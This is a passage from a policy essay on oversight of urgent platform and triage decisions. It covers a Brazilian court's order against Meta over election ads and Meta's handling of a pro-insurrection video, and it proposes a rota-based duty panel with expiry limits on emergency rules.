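The court handled the lack of time well. It didn't have to establish Meta's motives before the vote, because equal treatment was a reasonable demand whether the restrictions were sabotage or a software fault. It left the question of blame until afterwards, when it had more evidence. The fine was small, however, at about 5% of the more than 144 million reais that Brazilian campaigns had paid Meta in the first month of the election period.

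A riskier part of the order required Meta to suspend, within 24 hours, election advertising that parties and coalitions had not officially bought. This silenced people who weren't part of the case, and they could not run their advertisements after the election.

Leaving content up can be just as final. In January 2023 a Facebook video urged Brazilians to storm their Congress. Seven moderators reviewed reports about it and found no violation, although Meta's rules for high-risk places banned such calls. Rioters broke into the building five days after the video appeared. Meta removed the video on 20 January, as Engadget's *Oversight Board criticizes Meta for refusing to take down Brazilian pro-insurrection video* reports, and the Board ruled in June. Moderators had looked at the post in time, but nobody with more expertise checked their decisions.

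### A protocol for urgent decisions

An oversight body should keep a duty panel of three on a weekly rota: an expert, someone from the groups the system affects and a member of the public. Two votes would be enough to decide. The panel should be able to pause a decision or a whole list, because finding an error is of little use if nobody can act on it. No study has tested the periods suggested below.

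| Stage | Scarce treatment | Posts and accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | Publish the rule, ask affected groups to comment, and run it on real records | Publish the rules for elections and crises, and say which accounts a machine may not disable alone |
| First two hours | The panel checks disputed data and arithmetic | The panel confirms, changes or lifts the restriction |
| First measure | Treat those who qualify under any sensible rule, and hold back a tenth of the supply for corrections | Label the post or pause one feature before closing the account |
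| Expiry | An emergency rule ends after 14 days | A restriction ends after 48 hours unless a person renews it, and a changed threshold after 14 days |
| Full review | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |

Holding back a tenth of the supply would have given Stanford 500 doses for people the formula had missed. A reserve wouldn't work for ventilators, because an unused machine doesn't help a patient who is dying now, and taking someone off a ventilator is irreversible. Patients in that position depend on the testing done beforehand and on a second person checking the score.

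For speech, the panel should judge whether a measure is reversible by how much time remains before the relevant event, such as an election. Pausing a campaign's advertising for two days is much more severe on the weekend before a vote than months earlier. When leaving a post up and taking it down could both do permanent harm, the panel should compare how likely and how serious each harm is, and write down its reasons in a few lines. The person affected should get a notice immediately, even if the full reasons follow later.

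Members who made the urgent decision should give evidence at the full review but not vote, because people are reluctant to admit their mistakes. The review should cover the rule as well as the case.

### Do emergency powers outlast the emergency?

Civil libertarians object that emergency powers rarely end on time. Meta's lowered thresholds were still in place after two months, and its worldwide COVID-19 misinformation rules lasted until 2023. An expiry date may not help much if renewal is easy. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept one concerning Iran in force since 1979.

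The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter method in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A legislature would need a 60% majority to extend emergency powers the first time, 70% the second time and 80% after that. In an oversight body of 15, that would mean nine votes, then 11, then 12.

This creates a risk, because four members could end a triage rule while the intensive care wards were still full. But the body can use the first extension to consult people and adopt an ordinary rule, which needs only a simple majority. A long pandemic may justify strict rules throughout, but lack of time justifies skipping consultation only for the first two or three months.

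Operators may also call something an emergency to avoid an argument. For example, the US transplant network's emergency vote on its lung score addressed a problem that officials linked to a policy more than two years old. An oversight body should therefore set emergency triggers in advance that outsiders can check, such as the share of intensive care beds in use or the number of days before an election. It should also publish how often the duty panel acted and how many of its decisions the full review reversed.
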